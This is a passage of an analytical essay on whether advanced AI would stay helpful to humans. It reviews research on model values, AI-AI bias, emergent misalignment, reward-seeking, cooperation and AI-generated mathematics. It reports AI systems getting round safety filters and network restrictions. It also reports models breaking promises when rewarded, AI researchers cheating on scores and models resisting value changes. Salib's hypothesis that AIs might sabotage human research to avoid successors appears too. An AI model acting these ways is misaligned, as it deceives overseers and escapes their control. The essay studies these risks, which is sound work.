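Opus 5 mostly wanted to be consulted. Like Opus 3, it wanted somebody to listen to it, but its aim was to influence decisions about AI models, not to teach anyone. In interviews, it showed little sign of wanting to preserve itself, a goal that instrumental convergence predicts. But an interview would not reveal such a goal if the model had a reason to hide it.

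In interviews with Opus 5, 97 per cent of its responses included a warning that its reports about itself were unreliable, and 74 per cent included a warning that it might be positive only because of its training. Anthropic accepts that this concern is valid, but thinks the warnings may come from discussions of the problem in Opus 5's training data, not from unusual insight into itself. Zvi Mowshowitz similarly complained in *Opus 4.7 Part 3* that an earlier model answered questions about its welfare as though someone had trained it how to answer them.

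Anthropic also questioned an early version of Opus 5 that had learned only to predict text. Its answers varied much more than the final model's and were sometimes incoherent. Most of the final model's views settled early in the training that followed. That training seems to have produced the stable preferences, which are no less real for being learned, like a person's manners. But if the same training taught the model how to describe itself, its descriptions can't independently confirm what it would do.

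A model that readily helps can still share bad information. Anthropic found a surprising number of cases where Opus 5 confidently stated an answer even though it was unsure. Opus 5 was more accurate overall than its predecessor but made up facts slightly more often.

### How models weigh humans against AIs

A helpful model might still value AIs more than people. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues studied what 23 models value by asking them to choose between two outcomes at a time from a list of 500. The list included "You receive a pet parrot" and AIs gaining the legal right to own property. The models could answer only "A" or "B". The researchers asked each question several times, with the outcomes in both orders, because a model's answer may change.

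They then looked for a set of values that would explain the answers. In their method, each outcome *x* has an average value *μ* and a spread *σ*, which allows for inconsistency. The chance that the model prefers *x* to *y* is

*P*(*x* over *y*) = Φ((*μ*ₓ − *μ*ᵧ) / √(*σ*ₓ² + *σ*ᵧ²))

Φ is the cumulative standard normal curve, which turns the gap between the two averages into a probability. If the averages are equal, the model chooses each outcome half the time. If they differ by as much as the combined spread, it chooses the outcome with the higher average about 84 per cent of the time.

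The larger the model, the better this method explained its answers. A model contradicts itself if it prefers a parrot to a car, a car to a house and a house to a parrot. The largest models had a less than 1 per cent chance of contradicting themselves this way. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that these models have value systems of their own rather than just repeating scattered opinions from their training data.

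Some of the values were disturbing. The researchers calculated that OpenAI's GPT-4o valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American, valued the wellbeing of other AIs above that of some humans, and would give up about ten American lives for one Japanese life. More capable models tended to be more opposed to having their values changed. They were also more opposed to gaining power by coercion, which fits less well with the idea that they would sacrifice people for their own benefit.

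If a superintelligence acted on values like GPT-4o's, it would not be indifferent to people, but it would favour AIs over some of them. However, the figures for lives and wellbeing are less solid than they look. The researchers assumed that *N* units of a good are worth *a* ln *N* + *b* to the model, where *a* measures how much it responds to quantity. If two goods have the same *a*, the exchange rate between them is

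*e*^((*b*₁ − *b*₂)/*a*)

Halving *a* while *b*₁ and *b*₂ stay the same squares the rate, so a rate of ten lives for one becomes a hundred for one. A model whose answers depended little on the number of lives in the question could therefore appear to value some people far less than others, even if it had only a slight preference between them.

The forced choice also causes difficulty because a model that considered two lives equally valuable could show this only by choosing each answer about half of the time. GPT-4o may also deny valuing one country's people above another's if asked directly. Mazeika and colleagues treat the pattern of its choices as better evidence than such a denial, but both consist only of words.

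The researchers also checked whether the values carried over to open questions, such as which painting a model would save from a fire. The largest models named the option they valued most in over 60 per cent of cases. This makes the values more credible, although the test only measured what the models said they would do.

### A taste for machine-written text

*AI-AI Bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2024) also tested favouritism, but without asking models about their values. Models had to recommend one of two products or papers. Both descriptions were of the same item, one written by a person and the other by an AI. A revised version, published in PNAS in 2025, also included films.

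*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) reanalysed the 21,828 valid choices behind the published results. For products, models chose GPT-4's description between 77 and 95 per cent of the time, while human judges chose it 36 per cent of the time. For scientific papers, the 2024 version found that human judges also tended to prefer GPT-4's abstracts, so GPT-4 may have written better ones. Better writing doesn't explain the gap for products as easily. Laurito and colleagues suspect that AI prose leads a model to rate whatever it describes more highly.

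Żatuchin then tested whether models preferred their own writing to that of other models. After adjusting for how much all the other models liked each model's writing, he found that models favored their own by only 1.9 percentage points, which could easily be chance. The study would probably have detected an advantage of 3.4 points or more. The models shared a preference for AI writing but showed no clear preference for their own.

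When screening job applicants, however, models may prefer résumés written by the same model, according to research by Jiannan Xu, Gujie Li and Jane Yi Jiang described by the University of Maryland's Smith School of Business (2026). Models may also favour AI as a subject. In *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026) changed only the title of a job from a non-AI one to a closely matched AI one, and the salary models predicted rose by about 10 per cent. Enthusiastic human writing about AI could be the cause.

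None of this shows that models care about other AIs, since they may just like a familiar style. But if AI agents did most of the buying and hiring, this preference could still put people who write their own advertisements or applications at a disadvantage. It would also weaken the hope that a curious AI would value human critics, if it made the AI underrate their criticism because of how they wrote.

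The reanalysis also shows how unstable forced choices can be. In one set of trials, a model picked the first text 11 per cent of the time, while in another set a different model did so 92 per cent of the time. In the typical set, the order of the texts decided the choice on about 40 per cent of the items. GPT-3.5 picked the first text 11 per cent of the time in one run and 49 per cent in another run of the same test on the same day.

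Showing each pair of options in both orders, as Mazeika and colleagues also did in *Utility Engineering*, stops a consistent bias towards the first or second answer from favouring either option. But it makes a model that always picks the first answer look the same as one that has no preference. It also can't correct for biases that change from one run to the next. The older models in these trials may have had more of this problem than the largest ones in *Utility Engineering*, which rarely preferred A to B, B to C and C to A. Even so, it would be a mistake to treat the value GPT-4o's choices put on a human life as a fixed fact about the model.

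### When agents affected outsiders

In 2026, AI agents harmed outside organisations as a side effect of pursuing goals that developers had set them in tests. This limited example might seem to confirm that AI systems are indifferent to people.

An agent may have been indifferent, knowing that it was affecting real people but giving this no weight. It could also have mistaken a real company's computers for part of a simulation, since tests often take place in simulated environments. Or its developers may have rewarded it for reaching a goal without making clear what it must leave alone.

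Each explanation would need a different test. An agent that had made a mistake should stop when it learns that the computers belong to somebody else. An agent with faulty instructions should stay within a boundary once somebody states it. An indifferent agent might also obey the boundary, so obedience would not prove that it cared. To detect indifference, researchers would need a safe simulation in which the agent believed outsiders were real, knew its plan would hurt them and had no rule against it.

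Anthropic's monitoring of Opus 5 inside the company provides some related evidence. The model occasionally tried to get round safety filters or network restrictions, and more rarely tried to use a service without permission. This happened in fewer than 0.01 per cent of monitored responses. In these cases the model was trying to finish the user's task, and Anthropic found no sign of an independent goal.

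That is reassuring about secret plans but not about indifference, because an agent that breaks a rule to finish its task has put the task before the rule. Even at a rate of 0.01 per cent, a billion responses would include 100,000 such attempts.

Error and faulty instructions can probably explain much of what happened in 2026 without any hostility towards people. It is still unclear how much weight the agents would have given to outsiders they recognised as real. A model that prefers the more beneficial of two task descriptions might still neglect people its own task doesn't mention.

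### Disposition or instruction

Almost all of this evidence has the same weakness. Most tests include an instruction or at least a question. Because developers train models both to help and to follow instructions, either kind of training could explain why a model helps in these tests.

A modified version of the experiment by Yadav and colleagues could separate them. An agent doing its own work would have information that it knew a person needed for theirs, but nobody would ask for it. Sending it would again cost nothing and earn nothing. The researchers would tell some agents to cooperate and others to maximise only their own earnings, and would give the rest no instruction about other people. They could also replace the person with a copy of the model, to see whether the agent treated the copy differently.

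Suppose a model sent the information 95 per cent of the time when told to cooperate. The instruction could not explain most of that helpfulness if the model still sent the information 90 per cent of the time without it, but would explain nearly all of it if the rate fell to 10 per cent. Four hundred independent trials with the instruction and 400 without it would be enough to keep the margin of error for each rate to no more than about 5 percentage points.

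The agent would have to believe nobody was checking, or it might share only to make a good impression. The researchers would also have to vary the wording and layout, since these can change a model's choices a lot.

Researchers could then charge the agent for sharing. A bonus worth a tenth of a task made o3 much more cooperative. A charge of the same size would show whether a generous model kept sharing at a loss, and raising the charge would show when it stopped. Helpfulness would be a disposition if the model kept telling people useful things without an instruction, an audience or a reward, even at a small charge. If it stopped as soon as the instruction to cooperate was removed, it had only been following that instruction.

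## Whether a disposition to help would survive growth

If developers succeed in making an AI care about people while it is still about as capable as they are, it would have a reason to go on caring, because it would judge any change to itself by what it already cared about, as the mother does in Hinton's example. Omohundro and Bostrom both listed protecting one's goals as an instrumental goal that almost any agent would share.

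This gives the AI a motive to keep its concern for people, but it must also be able to do so. A superintelligence might redesign itself many times. If each redesign had an independent 99 per cent chance of leaving the concern intact, the concern would have only a 37 per cent chance of surviving 100 redesigns. Raising that to 90 per cent would require a chance of about 99.9 per cent at each redesign.

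### An AI that declines to improve itself

The law professor Peter Salib, who with Goldstein proposed legal rights for AIs, thinks this danger might stop an AI from improving itself. He argues in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024) that a more capable AI threatens a less capable one for the same reasons that it threatens humans.

He imagines an AI that makes paperclips and is considering building a better version. If its goal is to make as many paperclips as it can itself, a successor with a copy of that goal will want to be the one making them, and the two will compete for steel. The AI could avoid this by training the successor on a shared reward that counts every paperclip either of them makes. But the successor might still learn to want something else. The first AI may have come to value bending wire, because that was how it earned its rewards. If the successor finds that casting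 is faster, it may come to value casting, and the first AI would regard a world full of cast paperclips as a failure.

Researchers have observed this kind of error, known as goal misgeneralisation. In one experiment, they trained an AI to open chests with keys in a virtual world that always had more chests than keys. Then they moved it to a world with twice as many keys as chests. The AI collected every key before opening the last chest, although the spare keys were worthless.

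An AI could also just run faster on better chips, which seems unlikely to change its goals. Salib replies that a human mind running at enormous speed would find the slow world hard to deal with and might acquire new priorities. This argument is less convincing than the rest of his case, because the AI could speed up a little at a time and check whether its goals had changed.

Whether an AI would hold back depends on the order in which it gains three abilities: improving AI, recognising the danger of doing so, and giving a successor the right goals. Salib thinks it would recognise the danger first and learn to pass on its goals last. Almost anyone can understand the danger, few people can improve the best AI, and nobody knows how to give an AI exactly the goals they want. He therefore predicted that progress would level off for a while at roughly human ability, "at least if AIs have their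 way".

AIs that don't want to be improved may be improved anyway, since developers don't ask them. Salib accepts that humans could build a superintelligence directly, but suggests that the first few AIs able to improve themselves might agree not to, and might even sabotage human research to prevent a dangerous successor. *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, from If Anyone Builds It, argues instead that AIs probably will improve themselves once they can, because being smarter helps with almost any goal. AIs that didn't care whether their goals survived would also have no reason to wait, so they might overtake the cautious ones.

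If a successor's goals did change, the change would be hard to undo because, as Salib points out, the successor would want to keep its new goals.

The argument for stability and Salib's argument both assume that an AI has a definite goal, knows what that goal is, and has some control over its own changes. Salib's own account casts doubt on the second assumption. He says an AI's learned goals are scattered across billions of numbers that nobody can interpret. If so, the AI might not know exactly what it was protecting. Developers can alter the dispositions of today's language models without the models' consent, so experiments can test how fixed those dispositions are.

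### Narrow training that changed the whole model

In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Nature, 2026), Betley, Warncke and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks. In each, a user asked for help and the assistant supplied code with a security flaw without mentioning the flaw. The trained model wrote insecure code more than 80 per cent of the time.

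It also changed in ways unrelated to code. When someone asked for its philosophical thoughts about AIs, it said that AIs should enslave humans. When a user complained of boredom, it suggested searching the medicine cabinet for expired drugs. On eight test questions, 20 per cent of its answers were misaligned, compared with none from the original GPT-4o. The figure was about 50 per cent for the newer GPT-4.1, while weaker models hardly showed the effect. Betley and colleagues call this effect "emergent misalignment".

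The researchers ran three comparisons to find the cause. One model learned from secure code, and another learned to comply with harmful requests. A third learned from the same insecure code, but the users in its examples had asked for the flaws, perhaps for a class on computer security. None of the three changed in the same broad way. The third comparison is the most informative because the code was identical and only its apparent purpose was different. Supplying flaws for a class isn't malicious in the way that hiding them in a stranger's program is.

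Even training on number sequences could have this effect. The researchers told a model to be evil and asked it to continue number sequences, and it often used numbers such as 666. They then trained GPT-4o on these sequences, leaving out the instruction to be evil. GPT-4o also gave misaligned answers, most often when the questions had the same format as the training data.

Later studies suggest that such training strengthens a character the model could already play. One study found that training on insecure code strengthened patterns of activity inside a model, including a "toxic persona", which then influenced its answers to unrelated questions. The same kind of training also misaligned models that had previously only learned to predict text, so the effect doesn't depend on the training that turns a model into an assistant.

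This is strong evidence that a helpful disposition can be fragile, at least in models of this kind. A few thousand examples on one subject were enough to change how GPT-4o treated people in general. But in the persona study, the effect appeared only when at least 75 per cent of the code examples were insecure, and a little further training on harmless examples, even from a different field, noticeably reduced it.

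Betley and colleagues also warn that their questions may not predict how much harm a model would do in practice. The misaligned models gave malicious answers on many subjects but didn't pursue any particular goal. Developers probably wouldn't deliberately train a model to sabotage its users' code, but they might unknowingly reward it for cheating on tests. Other researchers have found that training on examples of cheating can cause emergent misalignment too.

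### What longer reinforcement learning does

An AI that grew far beyond human ability would probably need a great deal of reinforcement learning, so the effect of that training on honesty and cooperation matters. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) compares an early and a late version of a model from the same family as OpenAI's o3. The researchers trained both versions on invented documents. One set claimed that OpenAI's grader, which gives the model its rewards, scored only task completion, while the company's leaders demanded honesty. The other set swapped these priorities.

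The late version broke an explicit promise far more often when it believed that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and by the end of that training it did so 87 per cent of the time. Its honesty therefore depended heavily on what it thought would be rewarded. This is worrying because people may be unable to grade a superintelligence's work reliably. But the result comes from one family of models, and o3 also did unusually badly at sharing information with copies of itself.

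In *Coopshift*, Liu, Du and colleagues (2026) tested cooperation in seven families of language models, comparing versions trained only to predict text with versions that had further training. The models played seven games in which each player is tempted to exploit the others. In the six games with two possible moves, every version with further training cooperated less when it could see more of the previous rounds. In six of the seven families, this decline was steeper than in the version trained only to predict text. In some games, the versions with further training also reacted more strongly when cooperating meant giving up more.

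This result may be a bad sign, because a superintelligence would have a long history with people. But it can be sensible to cooperate less with someone who has cheated before, and the result is about how steeply cooperation fell, not whether trained models cooperated less overall.

*It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) tests whether a model's character survives later training that conflicts with it. The researchers first trained models to follow certain rules, and taught some of them values that explained the rules. They then rewarded the models either for complying with some requests they should have refused or for cheating on tasks. Every model that had learned to refuse less took harmful actions more often in a separate test. The researchers had also instilled a preference for America, which often faded.

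After learning to refuse less, models trained on the values behind their rules were about as harmful as models trained only on the rules, and about as likely to argue that a rule didn't apply. Mossakowski and Grass predicted that an AI would be more stable if it understood its own values. This result counts against a simple version of that prediction, though none of these models had the gradual, negotiated upbringing that they recommend. Character training did help with lying, since training to refuse less made an ordinary model lie more but barely changed how often the models with a trained character lied.

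*Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026) reports a more hopeful result. Two models received the same amount of reinforcement learning, but for one of them, 5 per cent of the training material rewarded beneficial traits. That model did better on 44 of 53 evaluations that were unlike its training, with an average gain of 9.1 percentage points. The evaluations covered honesty, cheating and safety, among other things. Reinforcement learning can therefore improve a model's behaviour if a small part of it rewards beneficial traits.

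Cooperation can also survive when a selfish player would abandon it. In a game that both players know will end, betraying the other in the last round carries no later penalty, and people typically cooperate only 10 to 20 per cent of the time. According to *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026), Anthropic's most advanced models still cooperated most of the time, and their written reasoning mentioned fairness. The study suggests that training had led them to value cooperation for its own sake. They might equally have been imitating fair-minded people, but the difference between companies' models suggests that training affects how well cooperation lasts.

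### AIs that repair other AIs

Developers could also repair a model's dispositions as they changed, and AIs might do much of the work. In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner tested this in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They chose ten well-understood faults, including deception, flattery and seeking power. For each fault, five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours inventing training methods, trying them on a small model and sharing their results.

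The researchers scored each method by the share of the gap it closed between the untrained model and a perfect result. They combined the scores from several tests using a geometric mean, so a method that brought no improvement on even one test scored zero overall. They also rejected methods that made the model clearly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

The best methods reduced all ten faults. They also worked on a test that the AI researchers had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. For seven of the faults, Chen and colleagues had ideas from 28 experienced human researchers, and the AIs beat the best of these after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favored the AIs, because the humans got only one attempt, while the AIs' figure was the best of about 150.

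In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 had to improve an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. In about 60 hours, it raised the model's score on a behavioural audit to 65 per cent, using only about 2,400 training examples. The released version, which had gone through Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72 per cent.

This is close to the situation Salib describes, in which an AI has to give a stronger AI the right goals. Sonnet 5 did much of this, at least for faults that people had already identified and could measure. But it was working towards a standard that humans had chosen, whereas Salib's AI would have to pass on its own goals, which it might not fully understand.

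The study leaves two doubts about whether such repairs would keep a growing AI helpful. Chen and colleagues didn't test whether the improvements would last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. They also caught the AIs doing the research cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 per cent, mostly by resubmitting the same model in the hope of a better score by luck. The cheating did little harm here, but an AI more determined to cheat might pass its own faults on to the model it was supposed to repair.

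### When everyone else reacts

An AI's disposition could stay the same and still stop being good for people. In *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026), Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues argue that developers train AI in a world that doesn't respond to it. A model learns from text people have already written, earns rewards from a fixed scoring system, and takes tests that never change. But after its release, people, institutions and other AIs adapt to it.

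The paper illustrates this with restaurants. Several AIs compete to get tables for their users and learn to make extra bookings that nobody intends to keep. The restaurants' AIs respond by overbooking, and prices rise because demand looks high. Fully booked restaurants end up with empty tables and hundreds of people can't get dinner, although each AI did what its owner wanted.

Trivedi and colleagues express the problem as a gap between an AI's performance in two worlds:

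gap = *J*(fixed world) − *J*(reacting world)

*J* is the total reward the AI can expect, with later rewards counting for less. When an AI exploits a pattern in other people's behaviour, it gives them a reason to change that behaviour. Suppose false bookings would get an AI's users five more tables a night if restaurants did nothing. If the restaurants' response takes eight tables a night away from those users, they end up with three fewer than before. The AI's training would still count the false bookings as an improvement.

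An obvious reply is that a superintelligence could predict how everyone would react. Trivedi and colleagues answer that people also react to predictions, and to what they think the AI expects of them, so there is always another reaction to predict. They add that even correct predictions wouldn't entitle an AI to decide for people who had no chance to object. The first answer is less convincing if the AI is powerful enough to control people's reactions, but the second would still apply.

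The paper uses "cooperation" in an unusual sense, to mean the process by which a society settles on one stable arrangement instead of another, so an AI could be kind to everyone and still fail to cooperate. The paper also assumes in its mathematical argument that other people's reactions make things worse for the AI, but they may not. For example, if people learn to ask a helpful AI better questions, its help becomes more useful. The paper shows how good intentions could fail after an AI's release, but it doesn't establish that they usually would.

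Its example of radiologists shows how this could happen to an AI that only wanted to help. Junior doctors learn to read scans with the AI's notes in front of them, and senior doctors get out of practice. Both increasingly accept what the AI suggests, and the AI then learns from their agreement. Eventually nobody notices its mistakes. To detect this in advance, developers would have to test AIs over many rounds with people and other AIs whose own behaviour could change.

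### Whether kindness could compete

Competition might also favour AIs that care less about people. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argued this in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). Natural selection occurs when individuals differ, they pass on their traits, and some traits help them spread. AIs meet these conditions, because developers copy and modify the successful ones. If companies and armies choose whatever gets results, an AI that deceives people or evades rules may spread faster than a scrupulous one.

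*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, argues that people could lose control without any AI trying to take it. Governments and companies look after people partly because they need them as workers, customers, taxpayers and soldiers. As AIs take over these roles, institutions have less reason to look after people, and institutions that spend less on people may do better. People with less money also have less political influence, so they find it harder to protect what they have left.

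How much kindness costs an AI in this contest depends on how much it spends. Suppose two AIs start at the same size, and one doubles its energy supply every year by reinvesting everything. The other spends a fraction *f* of its resources on people and grows more slowly in proportion. After *t* years, the first AI is larger by a factor of

2^(*f* × *t*)

Growing from humanity's present energy use to the Sun's whole output would take about 44 doublings. By then, a rival of this kind would be about 1.36 times as large as an AI that spent 1 per cent on people. If the AI spent only a millionth, the share Christiano discussed, the rival would be 0.003 per cent larger.

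Such small amounts would matter only in a very close contest. But caring about people can require giving up more than a share of income. An AI that waited a year for their consent before building its factories would be half the size of a rival that didn't wait, and an AI that refused to deceive anyone might lose a war. Competition is therefore more likely to eliminate patience and honesty than to eliminate a small allowance for human survival.

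Trivedi and colleagues argue that competition makes AIs more cooperative only when the parties meet repeatedly, can recognise one another, and can punish cheating before it does too much damage. They are responding to people who expect users and regulators to reject AIs that behave badly. The conditions often fail for AIs, since a developer can retrain a system or hide who is responsible for it. In experiments with simulated markets, language models have kept prices above the competitive level without anyone telling them to.

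A dominant AI would escape most of this pressure because it would have no serious rival, so it could devote as many resources as it liked to people. A group of AIs could do the same if its members kept to an agreement. Salib gives some reasons to think they could: there might be only a few of them, they might be able to show each other their code, and exact copies could predict one another's decisions.

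But AIs that can coordinate won't necessarily do so for people's benefit, as the pricing experiments show. A dominant AI would be free of competitive pressure, but it would first have to reach that position, perhaps by beating rivals that cared less about people. If its own concern for people were slightly wrong, no other AI would be strong enough to correct it, so the outcome would depend on the disposition it already had.

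### What successive generations could show

Developers often release new models, but they train each model's character again, so these releases provide little evidence about whether helpfulness survives growth. If ten generations in a row are helpful, this mainly shows that developers can instil helpfulness ten times.

Researchers could test this by taking a model from each generation just after its character training and measuring how often it volunteered useful information when doing so put it at a slight disadvantage. They would then give it a long course of reinforcement learning on hard, unrelated tasks, with no further character training, and measure again. Dividing the second rate by the first gives the share of the disposition that survived. A model that volunteered information 90 per cent of the time before the course and 81 per cent afterwards would have kept 0.9 of it.

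The trend in this number would show which view was closer to the truth:

- If it rose from one generation to the next, say from 0.9 to 0.94 and then 0.97, more capable models would be better at keeping their character, as the argument for goal preservation predicts.
- If it fell to 0.8 and then 0.65, growth would be making helpfulness harder to preserve.
- If it stayed at 0.9, greater capability would make little difference, but the losses could still add up. After ten such courses without repair, only about 35 per cent of the original disposition would remain.

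The researchers would need to repeat the test with models that believed different things about the grader, as in the o3 experiment. A model that volunteered information only when it expected a reward would still act helpful but no longer care about people. The researchers would also have to let the people and AIs in the test adapt to the model, and record how many training examples it took to repair any damage. If that number grew much faster than the models' abilities, repair might eventually fail to keep up.

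The series would have to continue as models gained more of their abilities from reinforcement learning, because Byrnes expects them to become ruthless only once they rely on it far more than on imitation. It would also have to end before an AI could control its own training, because after that the researchers might no longer be able to fix the problems they found.

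## Whether its knowledge could reach humans

An AI that wanted to share everything it knew might still be unable to convey it to humans. People talk far more slowly than machines can copy knowledge to one another. A harder problem is that people can use a new idea only if it connects with something they already understand.

### Weights and sentences

Hinton has often contrasted how AIs and people pass on what they learn. A neural network's knowledge lies in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. If two copies of a network study different books, they can combine the changes to their weights, so each benefits from both. Thousands of copies can do the same. People can't combine what they learn this way, because no two brains have the same wiring, and a connection strength that helped in one would be useless in another. A teacher can only produce sentences, which Hinton puts at about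 100 bits each, and pupils have to adjust their own brains until they would say something similar.

A model with a trillion weights, each stored in 8 bits, holds 8 trillion bits. In 2019, Christophe Coupé and colleagues compared 17 languages and found that speech carries about 39 bits per second on average. Reading out the whole model at that rate would take

8,000,000,000,000 ÷ 39 ≈ 205 billion seconds ≈ 6,500 years

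Two computers with a 100-gigabit connection could exchange the same weights in 80 seconds.

This calculation overstates the gap, because people don't need the weights to use what the AI has learned. Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li estimated in 2024 that language models store about two bits of factual knowledge per weight, which would cut the time to about 1,600 years. Most of those facts came from human writing, so the AI would have to pass on only what was new. A million people could also split the 8 trillion bits equally and finish listening in 57 hours, but none of them would know the whole, and they could put it together only by talking to one another.

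Some of the most valuable knowledge takes only seconds to convey. In 1847, Ignaz Semmelweis made doctors at a Vienna maternity clinic wash their hands in chlorinated lime, and the death rate fell from about 18 per cent to about 2 per cent within months. Many doctors still rejected his advice, partly because Semmelweis, working before the germ theory of disease, couldn't explain it in terms they accepted. A superintelligence could meet the same resistance, even if its advice were just as short.

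### What players learned from machines

Board games provide the best evidence of people learning from a machine that is far better than they are. Google DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023; published in PNAS in 2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked inside AlphaZero for ideas that human players lacked.

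Schut and colleagues searched for patterns in the activity of AlphaZero's neural network that distinguished the lines of play it chose from those it rejected. They kept a pattern only if a weaker version of the network could learn it from examples and if it fitted AlphaZero's games better than human ones. Four top chess grandmasters then tried to solve positions that illustrated these concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and tried new positions of the same kind. All four improved. The researchers conclude that AlphaZero has some knowledge that humans lack but can understand.

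The grandmasters learned from AlphaZero's moves without any verbal explanation, so an AI can teach an expert something even if it is bad at explaining itself. It doesn't have to want to teach either, since the researchers extracted the concepts themselves. But the researchers had filtered out every concept a weaker network couldn't learn, so the experiment can't show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could acquire. There were also only four players, and some of their improvement may have come from practice.

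Professional Go players had the chance to learn from AI after DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Minkyu Shin and colleagues later used a superhuman program to assess 5.8 million moves that professionals had made between 1950 and 2021. The quality of play had changed little for decades, then rose clearly after AlphaGo appeared. Players also tried moves that nobody had recorded before, and these tended to be good.

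After 2017, Go players could run a strong program, Leela Zero, on their own computers and see how it rated each move. Sukwoong Choi and colleagues found that professionals then improved most in the early part of the game, and that younger players gained more than older ones. Opening positions recur often, so players can memorise good replies to them, while later positions rarely repeat. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from memory and not from a deeper understanding of Go.

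People can sometimes achieve a great deal with a little knowledge from a machine. In 2023, an amateur, Kellin Pelrine, beat a leading superhuman Go program in 14 of 15 games without a computer's help during play. He slowly surrounded one of the program's groups while making distracting moves elsewhere, a trick that another program had discovered and that can be explained in one sentence.

### Having a result, checking it and understanding it

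On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems. OpenAI claimed full solutions for 63 per cent of the families and solutions of special cases for another 27 per cent. The average result took about three hours of computing on ChatGPT Pro.

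About 42 per cent of the results came with a complete proof in Lean, a programming language for writing mathematics that a computer can check. A small program called the kernel rejects any step that doesn't follow from the earlier ones. For the other results, readers had only the manuscripts. OpenAI withdrew three of these the next day because of a sign error and revised 14 others, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be right or repairable, but some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

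The manuscripts were hard to read even for specialists. In ACS's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems. The colleague found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI slop, as Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports, while Hector Pasten in Chile thought the ones he had seen cited other people's work better. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London went through 30 manuscripts in his own field and thought seven were significant.

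The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had spent years working towards a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many optimisation problems. The release included a proof of the conjecture with a Lean certificate. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) quotes the messages that Moshkovitz, his wife, sent him that night. She found the paper impossible to read without AI help and called its central construction "some alien craziness". When she asked GPT-6 Astra what one part of the construction was for, it put together an answer from claims scattered through the paper.

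People understood another result, a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, much faster. This is a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis, which describes how prime numbers thin out along the number line. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that experts unpacked the proof within two weeks and found no new concepts in it. The proof combined well-known ideas in a surprising way, and two of the people studying it, Maksym Radziwiłł and Alexander Dunn, had pioneered some of the techniques. People probably absorb new knowledge fastest when they already know most of the ideas behind it. It may also have helped that people had edited the write-up for readability, which The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* lists among the exceptions to OpenAI's usual procedure.

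On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, written in about 17 million lines of Lean. Alpöge chose the approach, and Claude supplied key steps. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* quotes his warning that his own summary of Claude's parts "might make zero sense".

*A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) describes how the Lean community tested the proof the next day. Several independently written checkers accepted it, and two tools confirmed that it proved the standard formal statement of the hypothesis. The second check matters because Lean shows only that the code proves whatever statement is at the top of the file. James Maynard of Oxford was 98 or 99 per cent confident in the proof. But mathematicians had long believed the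 hypothesis, and Maynard said they really wanted to know why it was true.

Within days, on 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic used Claude to cut the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis to about 76,000 lines. At five seconds a line without a break, reading the original would take almost three years, and reading the short version four and a half days. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo explained the basic argument in 15 steps, as Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* reports, and *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) condenses it to three sentences. Neither summary replaces the details. Rubinstein's 265-page account still had gaps, according to Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026). Two longer reconstructions, of 1,155 and 1,687 pages, relied heavily on AI, and at the end of November nobody had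 yet fully and independently reviewed them.

People therefore had a certified theorem before they had a certified explanation, and an explanation may not match the proof that was checked. In September, OpenAI had published a solution to a problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. A team including Anders Hansen of Cambridge found that its Lean proof did not correspond to the written one. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution, and that OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. A reader who studied the paper could have learned an argument that no computer had checked. An AI that wanted to mislead people could attach a false explanation to a true theorem.

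Some experts have accepted an AI's proof without claiming to follow it fully. In November, five physicists approved OpenAI's proof that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, has a sound mathematical basis. They confirmed that about a million lines of Lean code addressed the right problem. According to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, they said "we do not claim to fully understand" the 1,147-page written proof.

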